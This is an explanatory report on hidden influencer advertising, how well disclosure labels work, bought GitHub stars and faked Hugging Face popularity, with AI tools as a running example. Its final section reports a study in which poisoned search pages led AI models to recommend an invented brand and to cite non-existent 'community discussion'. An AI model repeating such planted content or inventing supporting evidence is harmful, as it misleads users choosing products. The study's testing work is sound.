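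Enforcement has been light for ordinary sponsored posts. *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025) reports that, as of early 2025, the FTC had never fined an influencer for hiding an ad and had fined only one brand, the tea and skincare company Teami. Teami paid $1 million. Customers have since begun to sue, and Digiday's *In creator marketing, loose disclosures are finally catching up* (2025) counted at least six companies facing class actions over undisclosed posts.

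The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already bans disguised advertising. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply directly in every member state. The proposal would add nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). One of its aims is to make influencers mark advertising more clearly (Haug, *EU-forslag*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it.

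In the United Kingdom, the industry's code requires advertising to be "obviously identifiable as such." The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which applies the code, concluded in *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2026) that the rules were sound but that creators needed clearer guidance on how to follow them. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the consumer law behind the code, without first going to court.

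All of these rules concern commercial endorsements, and they mostly don't reach posts about AI policy that political groups pay for.

### How many paid posts carry a label

Hidden ads are hard to count because they look like ordinary posts. In the largest attempt, Ershov and colleagues chose 268 brands with verified Twitter accounts, more than 500,000 followers and at least ten labelled sponsored posts in 2021. They downloaded the posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned these brands. Of those posts, 773,393 had a label such as #ad and 100,737,164 had none.

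The researchers wanted a program that could sort the unlabelled posts into paid and unpaid by their wording. Such a program normally learns from known examples of each kind, but they had no posts they knew to be hidden ads and none they knew to be unpaid, so they had to find substitutes.

The researchers used labelled ads as examples of hidden ads, assuming that brands want the same selling language whether or not the creator adds a label. To find examples of unpaid posts, they listed the 20 most common two-word phrases in unlabelled posts, such as "last night" and "customer service", and the 20 most common in labelled ads, such as "use code" and "limited edition". They then chose unlabelled posts that contained a phrase from the first list and none from the second. This makes sense only if most unlabelled posts are unpaid, so that the phrases on the first list come from genuine conversation.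 Finally, the researchers deleted the listed phrases from the posts so that the program had to learn from the other words.

On posts that it had not seen in training, the program correctly classified 91.8% of the unpaid examples and 89.2% of the ads. It then classified 76% of the remaining 97 million unlabelled posts as unpaid and 24% as ads. Some of that 24% must be false alarms, because the program also flags 8.2% of unpaid posts. If *u* is the true share of unpaid posts, the program should classify as unpaid 91.8% of those, plus the 10.8% of ads that it misses:

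0.760 = 0.918*u* + 0.108(1 − *u*)

Solving this gives *u* ≈ 0.80, so about 20% of these posts were hidden ads. After the researchers added back the posts they had used as unpaid examples, hidden ads made up 18.8% of all unlabelled posts. That is about 19 million hidden ads, compared with 773,393 labelled ones, so 96.1% of ads were not disclosed.

To find a lower bound, Ershov and colleagues retrained the program using a random sample of unlabelled posts, including any hidden ads, as the examples of unpaid content. This deliberately biased the program towards classifying ads as unpaid, so it should undercount them. The non-disclosure rate was still 81.7%. When they used ChatGPT to sort the training examples instead, the rate was 97.4%.

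A non-disclosure rate is the share of ads that creators leave unlabelled, but it is easily mistaken for the chance that an unlabelled post is an ad. At the lower bound, the 773,393 labelled posts make up 18.3% of all ads, so there were about 4.2 million ads, including 3.45 million hidden ones. Those hidden ads are only 3.4% of the 100.7 million unlabelled posts. The same calculation with the main estimate gives about 19%, close to the paper's 18.8%. So even if creators hide nearly all of their ads, most unlabelled posts that mention a brand can still be sincere.

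The main estimate depends heavily on how often the program wrongly flags unpaid posts as ads. The researchers measured this rate on posts they had chosen for sounding conversational, but a fan who shares a giveaway or raves about a new phone writes more like an advertiser. If the program wrongly flagged 20% of unpaid posts instead of 8.2%, the estimate would fall from 19 million hidden ads to 5.6 million. The non-disclosure rate would fall much less, from 96% to 88%, because there are so few labelled ads. Labelled ads would outnumber hidden ones only if the program wrongly flagged almost 24% of unpaid posts. The conclusion that most paid posts on Twitter had no label is therefore much safer than the exact figure of 96%.

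Stricter guidance made little difference. The average brand's non-disclosure rate fell from 98.4% in 2014 to 94.4% in 2021, while the FTC issued several rounds of instructions. In December 2019 it told creators to put the label at the start of a post, and only nine of the 268 brands showed a sharp change. Those nine, which included Disney and Best Buy, also began to label more of their ads. Brands founded after 2000 had a non-disclosure rate about two percentage points higher than older brands. OpenAI and Anthropic were also founded after 2000, but the difference is small and the data end before the release of ChatGPT.

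### Other countries, and posts about AI

Audits elsewhere have found lower but still high rates of hidden advertising. According to Ershov and colleagues, the European Commission checked 576 influencers and found that only 20% systematically disclosed their advertising. The share of ads that went undisclosed could be lower than 80%, because an influencer who labels nine ads out of ten is not disclosing systematically.

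The ASA's figures count posts and are easier to use. *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media*, its audit of Instagram and TikTok in 2024, found that about 57% of influencer ads followed the rules, 9% had an unclear label and 34% had none. Its *Travel Influencer Disclosure Snapshot Report* (2026) found that 20% of 276 travel ads had an adequate label, 11% had a poor one and 69% had none. The travel audit used a curated sample from one industry, so the two reports can't show whether disclosure is getting worse.

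Enforcement seems to increase labelling. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2024) covers about a million posts by 400 influencers, 100 each from Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil and the United States. German influencers labelled 15% to 18% of their posts as advertising, compared with 1% to 3% in the other countries. The Netherlands has the same EU law on unfair practices as Germany, so the wording of the law can't explain the difference. But German courts had heard many cases about hidden advertising, while Dutch courts had not yet ruled on it.

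The German figure may partly reflect excessive caution. Some lower courts had suggested that influencers should label every post, so a few labels probably appeared on posts that nobody had paid for. Also, just 17% of the German accounts produced 80% of the German labels. Ershov and colleagues cite another study of Germany, which found that influencers still left 40% to 60% of their ads unlabelled.

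These rates determine how much a viewer can learn from a missing label. Suppose she thinks a creator's praise for an AI tool is equally likely to be paid or unpaid, and nobody labels unpaid posts. If she sees no label, the chance that the post is paid drops below 50%, and it drops further when a smaller share of paid posts goes unlabelled.

| Source of the rate | Paid posts with no label | Chance that this unlabelled post is paid |
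|---|---|---|
| UK influencer ads, 2024 | 34% | 25% |
| German influencers, middle of the range | 50% | 33% |
| UK travel ads, 2026 | 69% | 41% |
| Twitter, 2014 to 2021, main estimate | 96% | 49% |

On the Twitter figures, she should pay almost no attention to a missing label.

There seems to be no random audit of posts about AI products, so nobody knows which row applies to them. Academic research does little to fill this gap. *Computational studies in influencer marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that most focused on commercial results and gave limited attention to whether creators followed the law. About 68% of the studies did not mention which industry the influencers worked in.

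Estimates of the total number of paid posts vary widely with the assumed labelling rate. HypeAuditor's search found 141 Instagram posts in August 2026 with one of two ChatGPT partner tags. If those were all of the labelled posts, the total would be about 210 at the UK's 2024 labelling rate and about 3,600 at the Twitter rate. The lower figure is probably more accurate for OpenAI's official partners, because a well-known company has more to lose from a scandal and can require the tag in its contracts. Smaller companies have less reason to be careful about labelling.

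The best-documented AI case involves one of those smaller companies, the maker of Jenni AI, a writing tool for students. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified dozens of TikTok accounts that praised the tool, most of them run by young women. One account, created in August, had posted more than 100 videos. Over a third of the accounts did not mention Jenni in their profiles, and Indicator found no disclosure of payment in any video it checked. The company also ran an account of staged arguments between students and professors, which had over 8 million views.

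These videos made claims about AI as well as about a brand. One told students that using ChatGPT would get them expelled and that they should use "a proper ai" such as Jenni instead. A student who believed it would overestimate the danger of using ChatGPT and the safety of using Jenni.

Jenni's campaign fits a wider pattern. Indicator later examined more than half a dozen campaigns that paid creators to open new accounts and post hundreds of videos made to look spontaneous. The campaigns drew more than 2 billion views in total in about a year, and violations of TikTok's labelling policy were widespread. Most of the apps may not have been AI products, and Indicator was looking for deception, so its findings can't be used to estimate how often paid content goes unlabelled. They do show that a company can reach a very large audience with unlabelled paid videos.

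### Whether people notice a label

Most readers miss the labels on sponsored articles. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 people a paid article designed to look like news, with labels that differed in wording and position. Fewer than 8% recognised it as advertising. In a second experiment, they tracked the eye movements of 60 readers. About 90% looked at a label in the middle of the article, 60% at one below the article and 40% at one above it. People probably start with the headline and skip what is above it, where publishers often put the label.

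Amazeen and Wojdynski (2019), in *Reducing Native Advertising Deception*, ran a similar test with 738 American adults. They used an article about mobile banking that Bank of America had paid for, and again fewer than one in ten readers recognised it as an ad.

People are better at spotting ads when someone asks them to look for them. In July 2025 the research firm MTM showed 1,900 people in the UK a mock social media feed and asked them to mark each post as definitely, maybe or not an ad (ASA, *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing*, 2025). The feed included eight real influencer ads, and MTM randomly varied the label on each, so the effect of the label can be separated from the effect of the post.

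| Label on the influencer ad | "Definitely an ad" |
|---|---|
| No label | 49% |
| "AD" at the start of the caption | 57% |
| "Paid Partnership" | 57% |
| "#ad" within the caption | 55% |
| "#thanks" | 51% |
| "#gifted" | 48% |

A clear label raised recognition by about 8 percentage points, but "#gifted" did not raise it. This matters for AI because companies often give creators free access or credits instead of money. A creator who writes "gifted" may feel that she has been open about the arrangement, while her audience learns almost nothing from the label.

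"Commission Paid" had the highest score of any label, at 70%, but MTM tested it only on TikTok. The four TikTok ads were more obvious even without a label, averaging about 62%, so the gain was again about 8 points. The ASA also highlights a gain of 20 points for the best label on one post. That gain is probably overstated, because the label was picked afterwards as the best of eight, and with about 119 people seeing each version of a post, the difference between two versions has a standard error of around 6 points.

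The content of the post mattered more than the label. When the influencer named the brand aloud, 66% of responses were "definitely an ad", against 47% when she did not. MTM didn't randomise which posts named the brand aloud, so other differences between the posts may explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that viewers look first for a sales pitch, so they may not recognise a software demonstration as an ad if it has no obvious pitch.

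Viewers' suspicion is also a poor guide to which reviews are paid. Viewers marked 54% of the influencer ads as definitely ads, but they also marked 51% of the genuine reviews that way. On those figures, a viewer's feeling that she is watching an ad is almost no evidence that the review is paid (a likelihood ratio of about 1.06). The test used only four reviews, so the exact ratio means little, but a viewer who discounts everything that feels like advertising will disregard a lot of good evidence.

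In a smaller test, Ershov and colleagues removed the labels from sponsored tweets and showed them to active Twitter users, 34% of whom failed to identify the posts as sponsored. This looks better than the British result, but brands and creators had chosen to label these tweets, which may have been more openly commercial than the ads that creators hide.

### From recognising an ad to doubting it

Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that people build a working theory of how others try to persuade them and use it to defend themselves. Researchers divide this persuasion knowledge into recognising that a message is an ad and understanding the ad's purpose. The distinction matters because a reader can recognise an ad without becoming more sceptical of it.

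*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers that compared sponsored content with and without a label. It reports each effect as a correlation, which is positive if the label increased the response. The last column below converts the correlations into standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary, assuming equal numbers saw each version.

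| Response | Correlation with the label | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.255 | +0.53 |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.257 | +0.53 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.110 | +0.22 |
| Credibility of the source or message | −0.132 | −0.27 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.108 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or act | −0.023 | −0.05 |

On average, labels raise readers' recognition of paid content by about half a standard deviation and lower its credibility by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their effect on readers' intentions is too small to distinguish from zero. Results varied widely between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to the effect of any particular label.

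Eisend and colleagues then fitted a path model, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate step. In the model, a label increases recognition of the ad, which increases understanding of its purpose. That understanding makes people more resistant to the message and less likely to believe it, and both changes lower their opinion of the brand. Across all routes, a one-standard-deviation increase in understanding lowered brand attitude by 0.33 standard deviations. Recognition had almost no overall effect on brand attitude but improved memory for the brand name.

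A label that only helps readers spot an ad for a coding tool may benefit the sponsor, because readers may remember the tool's name and think no worse of it.

The model is weaker evidence than the basic effects because experimenters randomly assigned the labels but not readers' understanding or resistance. People who already disliked a brand may have been quicker to see a sales motive, which would produce the same correlation. Some of the model's links also come from only three or four estimates.

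Labels that appeared after the content were much more strongly associated with lower credibility (a correlation of −0.423) than all other labels (−0.014). Labels shown during the content had almost no effect on credibility. Readers who learn of the payment at the end may feel tricked and reconsider what they have just read. But these are comparisons between different experiments, so the late labels may also have differed in other ways.

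A label shown after the promotion could also lose its effect over time. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) reviewed experiments in which people became more persuaded over time because they still remembered a message after its source had stopped making them doubt it. The effect was stronger when the reason for doubt came after the message. Regulators also have good reason to prefer early labels because many viewers never reach the end of a video.

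The wording of labels also mattered. Labels that used the word "advertising" had a correlation of 0.418 with recognition, compared with 0.204 for other labels. Labels that mentioned the intent to persuade had a correlation of 0.449 with understanding, compared with 0.203 for those that didn't, although the higher figure is based on only six estimates. A label such as "This company paid me to persuade you to use its product" would therefore probably work better than "partner".

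Labels raised recognition of advertising among adults (0.300) but hardly at all among children and adolescents (0.019). They may therefore be nearly useless to the younger people who see AI companies' advertisements for homework help.

### When a label increases trust

A large field experiment gives a more favourable picture of how people handle labels. In *Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, Sahni and Nair (2020) varied how clearly a restaurant-search app marked paid listings for more than 200,000 users. Users behaved much the same whether the label was ordinary or very prominent, but differently when there was no label, which suggests that they understood the ordinary label. Many people who responded to an ad also kept searching before they chose a restaurant, so the ad had not rushed them into a decision.

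In a companion paper, *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*, Sahni and Nair found that telling users a listing was an ad increased calls to the restaurant by 77%. The effect was larger for restaurants with few ratings and for users searching outside their usual city. Users may have reasoned that a bad restaurant would not bother to advertise. They seem to have been right, because restaurants that advertised tended to have better ratings, both at the time and two years later.

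By the same reasoning, a paid campaign could be weak evidence in favour of an AI tool. But a sponsored video differs from a restaurant listing because the payment also gives a seemingly independent person a reason to be generous. A restaurant listing isn't presented as anyone's personal opinion, and diners could check the ratings beside it.

A sponsorship notice that promises honest opinions can protect a blogger's credibility. Hwang and Jeong (2016), in *This is a sponsored blog post, but all opinions are my own*, compared a plain notice with one that added this promise. Among readers who were sceptical of reviews, the plain notice made the blogger seem less credible, but the notice with the promise did not. A dishonest blogger could make the same promise just as easily.

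Sometimes the extra trust is reasonable. Willison gave readers a reason to think him honest when he told them that OpenAI had paid him to try GPT-5 before its launch. But readers could not learn from his disclosure whom OpenAI had chosen not to invite, and a company's choice of reviewers can mislead readers even when the reviewer they trust is honest.

Labelling some posts can also change how people see unlabelled ones. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false news headlines carried warnings, people judged the unmarked false headlines to be more accurate. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect, because readers could no longer assume that an unmarked headline had passed a check. The experiment used fact-checking warnings, so it is only an analogy for advertising labels. If advertising labels have the same effect, a partly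 enforced rule rewards creators who ignore it, because their posts look more independent when other creators' posts are labelled.

### Whether disclosure makes advisers exaggerate

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied how disclosure affects the person who discloses. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, after receiving advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

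| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, kept secret | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by about $4 more. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were higher than those of people who did not know about the conflict. The researchers suggested that advisers inflated their figures to make up for the expected discount, and that they felt freer to do so once they had given a warning.

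Later experiments have not always found this. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports an experiment in which advisers did not think deception more acceptable after a disclosure, and did not expect the disclosure to change the other person's behaviour much. Cain and colleagues, however, reported further evidence for their original finding in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

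Disclosure requirements can also discourage advisers from accepting a conflict of interest in the first place. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict turned it down more often when they would have to disclose it. Similarly, a creator who has to put "ad" on a video may refuse a product she would be embarrassed to promote. The coin experiment did not test for this effect, because its advisers could not refuse the incentive.

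Unlike the coin advisers, professional reviewers also need to keep their audience, and someone who buys a useless coding tool on their advice may stop watching. That should limit exaggeration about things viewers can easily check, though it does much less to keep claims about rare failures accurate. Overall, the evidence shows that disclosure can make advice worse, but not that it usually will.

Creators may also leave off the label because they worry about how audiences will react. Sponsored posts in Bertaglia and colleagues' data drew fewer likes and comments on average, but proper disclosure did not reduce engagement further. Ershov and colleagues cite other studies with mixed results. Some found that influencers lost trust or followers when they disclosed sponsorship, while others found that disclosure increased engagement for certain influencers. If Bertaglia and colleagues' finding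 holds generally, creators who hide ads to protect engagement may gain nothing by it.

### What liking a brand says about reliability

Most label experiments measure whether people like the brand, trust the source or intend to buy, not how often they believe the product works. A reader annoyed by an undisclosed ad can think less of the company behind an AI agent and still believe that the agent fixes 80% of bugs. She can also lower her estimate to 60% because she realises that the company chose the clips in the ad, yet still like the company.

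Credibility comes closest to factual belief, so it can be used to estimate roughly how much a label corrects viewers' beliefs. The viewer described earlier raised her estimate from 50% to 80% after seeing six successes that the sponsor could have found for almost any agent, so her error was about 30 points. If a label lowers estimates by 0.27 of a standard deviation, as it does credibility, and people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, it would remove about 7 of those 30 points. The true effect could be larger for a specialised claim that viewers have no other reason to believe, or close to zero if viewers treat a working demonstration as something they have seen for themselves.

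Even a perfect reader could not work out the right correction from an "ad" label, because the label doesn't include how many tasks the creator attempted. A creator who ran six tasks and showed all six would use the same "paid partnership" label as one who ran fifty and showed the best six, but the right estimate is 80% in the first case and 52% in the second.

An experiment on sponsored demonstrations could also test labels by showing the same video with no label, with "Paid partnership", and with a fuller notice such as "The sponsor paid for this video. The tool completed 6 of 15 tasks." If "Paid partnership" moved viewers' estimates of the tool's success rate by only a few points and the fuller notice moved them close to the real rate, regulators would do more good by asking for the number of attempts than for a bigger label.

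## Bought stars, fake followings and other manufactured popularity

Unlike a sponsored video, a popularity count can't carry a label showing that someone paid for it. GitHub, the code-sharing site, shows only the total number of stars for each project, so visitors can't tell how many came from people who liked the software and how many came from a seller. A developer who would discount a paid review may therefore trust a star count that was bought.

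### Why developers look at stars

A GitHub star is much like a "like" on social media, and any user can give one to a project. Some people use stars to praise a project and others to bookmark it, so even an honest count measures attention more than quality. But comparing two star counts takes seconds, while testing two programs properly can take days. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) describes stars as the most widely used measure of popularity on GitHub, which doesn't readily show how many people visit a project. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, users often choose a model by its downloads, its likes or how new it is, according to *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Chaturvedula, Sen and colleagues).

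This shortcut is reasonable as long as good projects collect more stars than bad ones. Suppose 30% of good coding tools and 5% of bad ones reach 1,000 stars honestly. A good tool is then six times as likely as a bad one to reach 1,000, and a developer who began at even odds should be 86% sure that a tool with that many stars is good. If one in five makers, whether their tool is good or bad, buys enough stars to reach 1,000, the shares become 44% and 24%. A good tool is then only 1.8 times as likely to reach 1,000, and the developer should be only 65% sure.

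*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports that startups also buy stars to impress investors, some of whom treat a high count as a sign that a product is viable. These purchases can work on investors even if they mislead no developers.

### How people buy stars, and how researchers find them

He and colleagues, who presented their study at a software engineering conference in 2026, describe three ways to get fake stars:

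- Merchants sell them, usually in batches of 50 or 100, on their own websites, in messaging apps and on shopping sites such as Taobao.
- Developers trade them, by joining exchanges or chat groups whose members star each other's projects.
- Companies reward people for them. The database project OceanBase offered gifts for stars in 2021, and its chief technology officer apologised.

All three break GitHub's rules. Rewarded stars are the least misleading, because they come from real people who have at least heard of the product. But people who want the gift will give a star regardless of what they think of the software.

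To find fake stars, He and colleagues built a program called StarScout and ran it on GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024, which include 326 million stars. One of the two patterns it looks for is low activity, where an account stars a single project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never acts again. Many genuine newcomers do that too, so StarScout ignores the pattern unless a project has at least 50 suspicious stars.

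The other pattern, called lockstep, comes from sellers who reuse accounts for many customers and have to deliver on time. In a small example with three accounts, A, B and C, the rule is that each project must receive stars from at least two of them within 30 days.

| Project | Stars from the three accounts | Two within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| X | A on 3 March, B on 9 March | Yes |
| Y | B on 1 June, C on 20 June | Yes |
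| Z | A on 5 September, C on 8 September | Yes |

The three accounts are in lockstep, even though none of them starred all three projects. If C had waited until December to star Z, Z would no longer fit the pattern. Three accounts could easily do this by chance, so StarScout requires at least 50 accounts and 10 projects, with each project getting at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days. Innocent groups could still occasionally meet these thresholds, for instance if a popular newsletter recommended the same ten projects to all its readers.

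StarScout flagged 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 projects. Many of those projects probably hadn't bought stars, because fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. To filter these out, He and colleagues kept only projects where fake stars exceeded 10% of the all-time total and where, in at least one month, there were more than 50 fake stars and they made up over half of that month's total. That left 18,617 projects with what they call fake star campaigns, involving 3.81 million stars from 301,000 accounts. The study's two best-known figures, 6.0 million stars and 18,617 projects, come from different stages of the analysis.

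The researchers tested StarScout on a malware campaign already exposed by another team, and it found 81% of the 847 projects and 76% of the 15,672 accounts. Outsiders can't prove that a star is fake, so He and colleagues checked for false alarms indirectly, by counting how many of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90% of those with campaigns were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%.

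These checks are convincing for malware, which GitHub deletes, but less so for AI startups, whose pages usually stay up. He and colleagues point out that even if StarScout were right 99% of the time, it would have wrongly flagged about 180 projects. Most of those would still be online, because ordinary projects rarely disappear. Only 1,783 flagged projects survived, so even at that accuracy, roughly one in ten of them could have been flagged by mistake.

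### How many of the projects were about AI

Fake star campaigns surged in 2024. In July, 3,499 projects had campaigns, about one in six of all projects that received at least 50 stars that month. But suspected fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars in any month, so most of the stars a developer sees are probably real.

Most of the deleted projects were probably malware. GitHub keeps no public copy of a deleted project, so He and colleagues had to judge by the names, many of which contained words like "crack", "cheat" and "wallet". They inferred that these projects were traps for people looking for pirated software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots.

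The researchers could read the surviving projects and sorted 580 of them by hand. About 23% were spam or phishing, and the next largest group, at 17%, was AI and language-model projects. Many of the AI projects were code for academic papers or products from startups. Applying the sample's shares to all the surviving projects gives roughly 270 AI projects, or about 1.5% of the 18,617 projects with campaigns.

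AI was more prominent among the projects that reached GitHub's Trending page, which lists projects that are quickly gaining attention. In an archive of the page that covers five programming languages, 78 projects with campaigns appeared, and 25 of them were about AI, more than in any other category. Some AI projects with suspicious stars therefore reached a page where developers look for new tools. This doesn't show that AI developers cheat more than others, because AI projects probably filled much of the page in those years anyway.

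### Whether bought stars attract real ones

He and colleagues also asked whether fake stars bring in real ones. They followed many projects month by month and used a panel regression to relate each month's real stars to the real and fake stars of earlier months. The main version, which covers 12,738 monthly observations, compares each project with itself, so lasting differences between projects, such as a famous owner, can't affect the result.

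| If a project had 1% more | Real stars one month later | Two months later | Each month after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| Fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

If a project that attracts 40 real stars a month had bought 200 fake stars instead of 100, the model predicts that it would gain about two more real stars in the next month and one more in the month after that, then about one fewer in every later month. On these figures, the extra purchase would leave the project with fewer real stars overall within half a year.

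But the regression can't establish that the fake stars caused any of this. A startup that buys stars for its launch probably also posts about the launch and emails journalists, which would bring in real stars at the same time. StarScout also misses some fake stars, which the regression then counts as real. If a seller delivers an order over two months and StarScout catches only the first half, the second half looks like genuine interest that followed the purchase. The fake stars may not have caused the later decline either, since a maker who buys stars because the product is struggling would have lost attention anyway. He and colleagues wanted to run a stricter test of whether one series predicts the other, but most projects had too short a history.

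In May 2023, Shen and Sood ran an experiment on 622 newly published Python packages. They randomly chose 100 and asked people they knew to star them. For 25 of the 100, they also bought 50 stars each from an online shop. By the end, the typical package with bought stars had 69 more stars than the typical package left alone, and the typical package among the other 75 had 19 more. Over the following months, Shen and Sood detected no difference in downloads, code contributions or other activity.

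Researchers inflated the download counts of 4,814 packages by using a script to download each one 100 times. These packages attracted no more downloads afterwards than 19,102 others.

The bought-star group was small, and 69 stars is far fewer than a large campaign would buy. Shen and Sood also deliberately kept the numbers too low for any package to reach the Trending page, so their experiment tested whether a higher star count influences people already looking at a package, not whether thousands of stars would bring in new visitors. The packages were also ordinary Python software. Developers can read a small package's code to judge it, but reading an AI agent's code won't tell them how often the agent will succeed, so they may rely more on popularity when choosing an agent.

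### AI agent projects in 2026

Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, applied a simpler test to 15 popular toolkits for building AI agents. They flagged a star if at least two of three things were true: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the project received at least 50 stars in the same hour. Only three projects had more than 5% of their stars flagged: Langflow (27.7%), AutoGPT (16.8%) and OpenAI's agent toolkit (5.9%).

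The AutoGPT figure is not evidence of cheating. About 61% of its stars arrived in busy hours, and about 28% came from accounts with empty profiles. If these two traits were independent, about 17% of stars would have both, which is almost exactly the share that Zhang and colleagues flagged. AutoGPT went viral in April 2023, gaining nearly 112,000 stars in a month, and many real people never fill in their profiles.

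Langflow's stars are harder to explain. More than a quarter came from accounts no more than a week old, compared with under 3% for AutoGPT. Zhang and colleagues suggest that news of IBM's purchase of Langflow's parent company may have drawn in newcomers, and they don't claim that anyone bought stars. Even if some of the stars were fake, the company need not have bought them, because sellers also star popular projects to make their accounts look real.

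AutoGPT shows that genuine popularity can mislead people about what AI can do. Its GitHub stars followed widely shared demonstrations in which it seemed to do research, write code and plan trips by itself. In practice, it tended to get stuck in loops that ran up users' bills. Removing every fake star would have left most of its count in place, and developers who took that count as evidence that the agent worked would still have been wrong.

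Zhang and colleagues prefer to count code contributors, who are much harder to fake than stars. LangChain, an older toolkit, had 41 contributors for every 1,000 stars, while AutoGPT had about 9 and Langflow fewer than 5. But this measure is biased against tools for people who don't program, such as Langflow, which lets users build agents by connecting blocks on a screen, because these tools attract few programmers.

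Criminals have begun to disguise malware as AI tools. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by the security company Island, reports about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons for AI agents. Public catalogues of AI tools listed the fake add-ons more than 600 times. On 30 November 2026, InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* described nine projects that borrowed the names of real AI software, including Qwen and DeepSeek-R1. It said such fakes were using bought stars to get onto GitHub's lists of popular projects. Two days later, Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*, reported a wider campaign on GitHub and Hugging Face, aimed at gamers, that used hundreds of thousands of stars.

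### Download counts and likes for AI models

In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI model became the top trending entry on Hugging Face. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the entry had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours and contained software that stole passwords. HiddenLayer examined the malicious code directly. It also found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the entry had names in one of two patterns, such as a first name and a surname followed by three digits, which is strong evidence that someone created them in bulk.

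HiddenLayer called the download figure "almost certainly artificially inflated" but did not trace the downloads. The inference is reasonable, because a script could manage 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, or about four a second. Hugging Face counts repeat downloads by the same user, according to its *Hub documentation*. Some downloads could still have come from real people who saw the model at the top of the list, so the number of victims is unknown.

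Download counts are more trustworthy in aggregate. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of openly available language models, notes that bots and automated systems inflate the totals, especially for small models, and that a single download can lead to very heavy use within a company. Even so, the counts correlate strongly with all the other usage data it found. They show fairly well which large model families people use, but reveal little about whether a day-old model is any good.

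### Votes, comments, clips and reviews

Makers of AI tools have the same reason to buy votes on sites such as Product Hunt, which ranks new products on launch day, or to pay for friendly comments on Reddit. There seems to be no public count of either comparable to the GitHub study's. Claims that a particular AI product received fake votes usually remain allegations, because only the site can see where the votes came from. Leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes face a similar risk.

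There is better evidence on networks of short-video accounts. In a clipping campaign, a company pays many account holders to post short excerpts from its videos, often at a set rate per thousand views. The political network Urban Legend spreads links in a similar way. Indicator documented the accounts and the missing ad labels in the paid video campaigns it investigated, but nobody has measured what viewers came to believe. The views in such a campaign can all be real, but the posts mislead people by giving the impression that many strangers discovered the same app independently, when one company paid for every post.

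US law now covers some of this. The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, which took effect in October 2024, bans companies from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product. It also bans payment that depends on whether a review is positive or negative. An AI company may still give users free credits for an honest review, but may not require five stars.

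The same rule bans the sale and purchase of fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers, likes or views from bots and stolen accounts. The ban applies to buyers who knew or should have known that the indicators were fake and used them to exaggerate their own importance for commercial gain. A startup that buys 500 GitHub stars from throwaway accounts and shows the total to customers seems to fit, if a court accepts GitHub as social media. Stars that real developers give in return for a gift fit less well. No reported case seems to have settled either point.

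### When an AI assistant repeats the promotion

Many people now ask a chatbot which product to use. The chatbot may search the web, read several pages and write a recommendation, so a company that can influence those pages can reach users who never visit them. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation. The trade site PPC Land reports that getting several company blogs to call a hot tub "highest-rated for sciatica" can make it ChatGPT's first suggestion. This is a marketer's claim, but researchers have since run controlled tests.

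Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, saved ten real search results for each of 225 consumer products. They replaced the main brand in some pages with an invented one and asked 12 AI models for a recommendation. When they altered the top three pages, the models recommended the invented brand 13% to 74% of the time. With the original pages, it never came up in 275 trials. A single altered page misled the most vulnerable models 27% of the time when it ranked first, but had almost no effect in any lower position.

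The misled answers often added false evidence of popularity. Some mentioned "community discussion" of the invented brand that appeared in none of the altered pages. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't help, and made the commercial models worse by an average of 24 percentage points.

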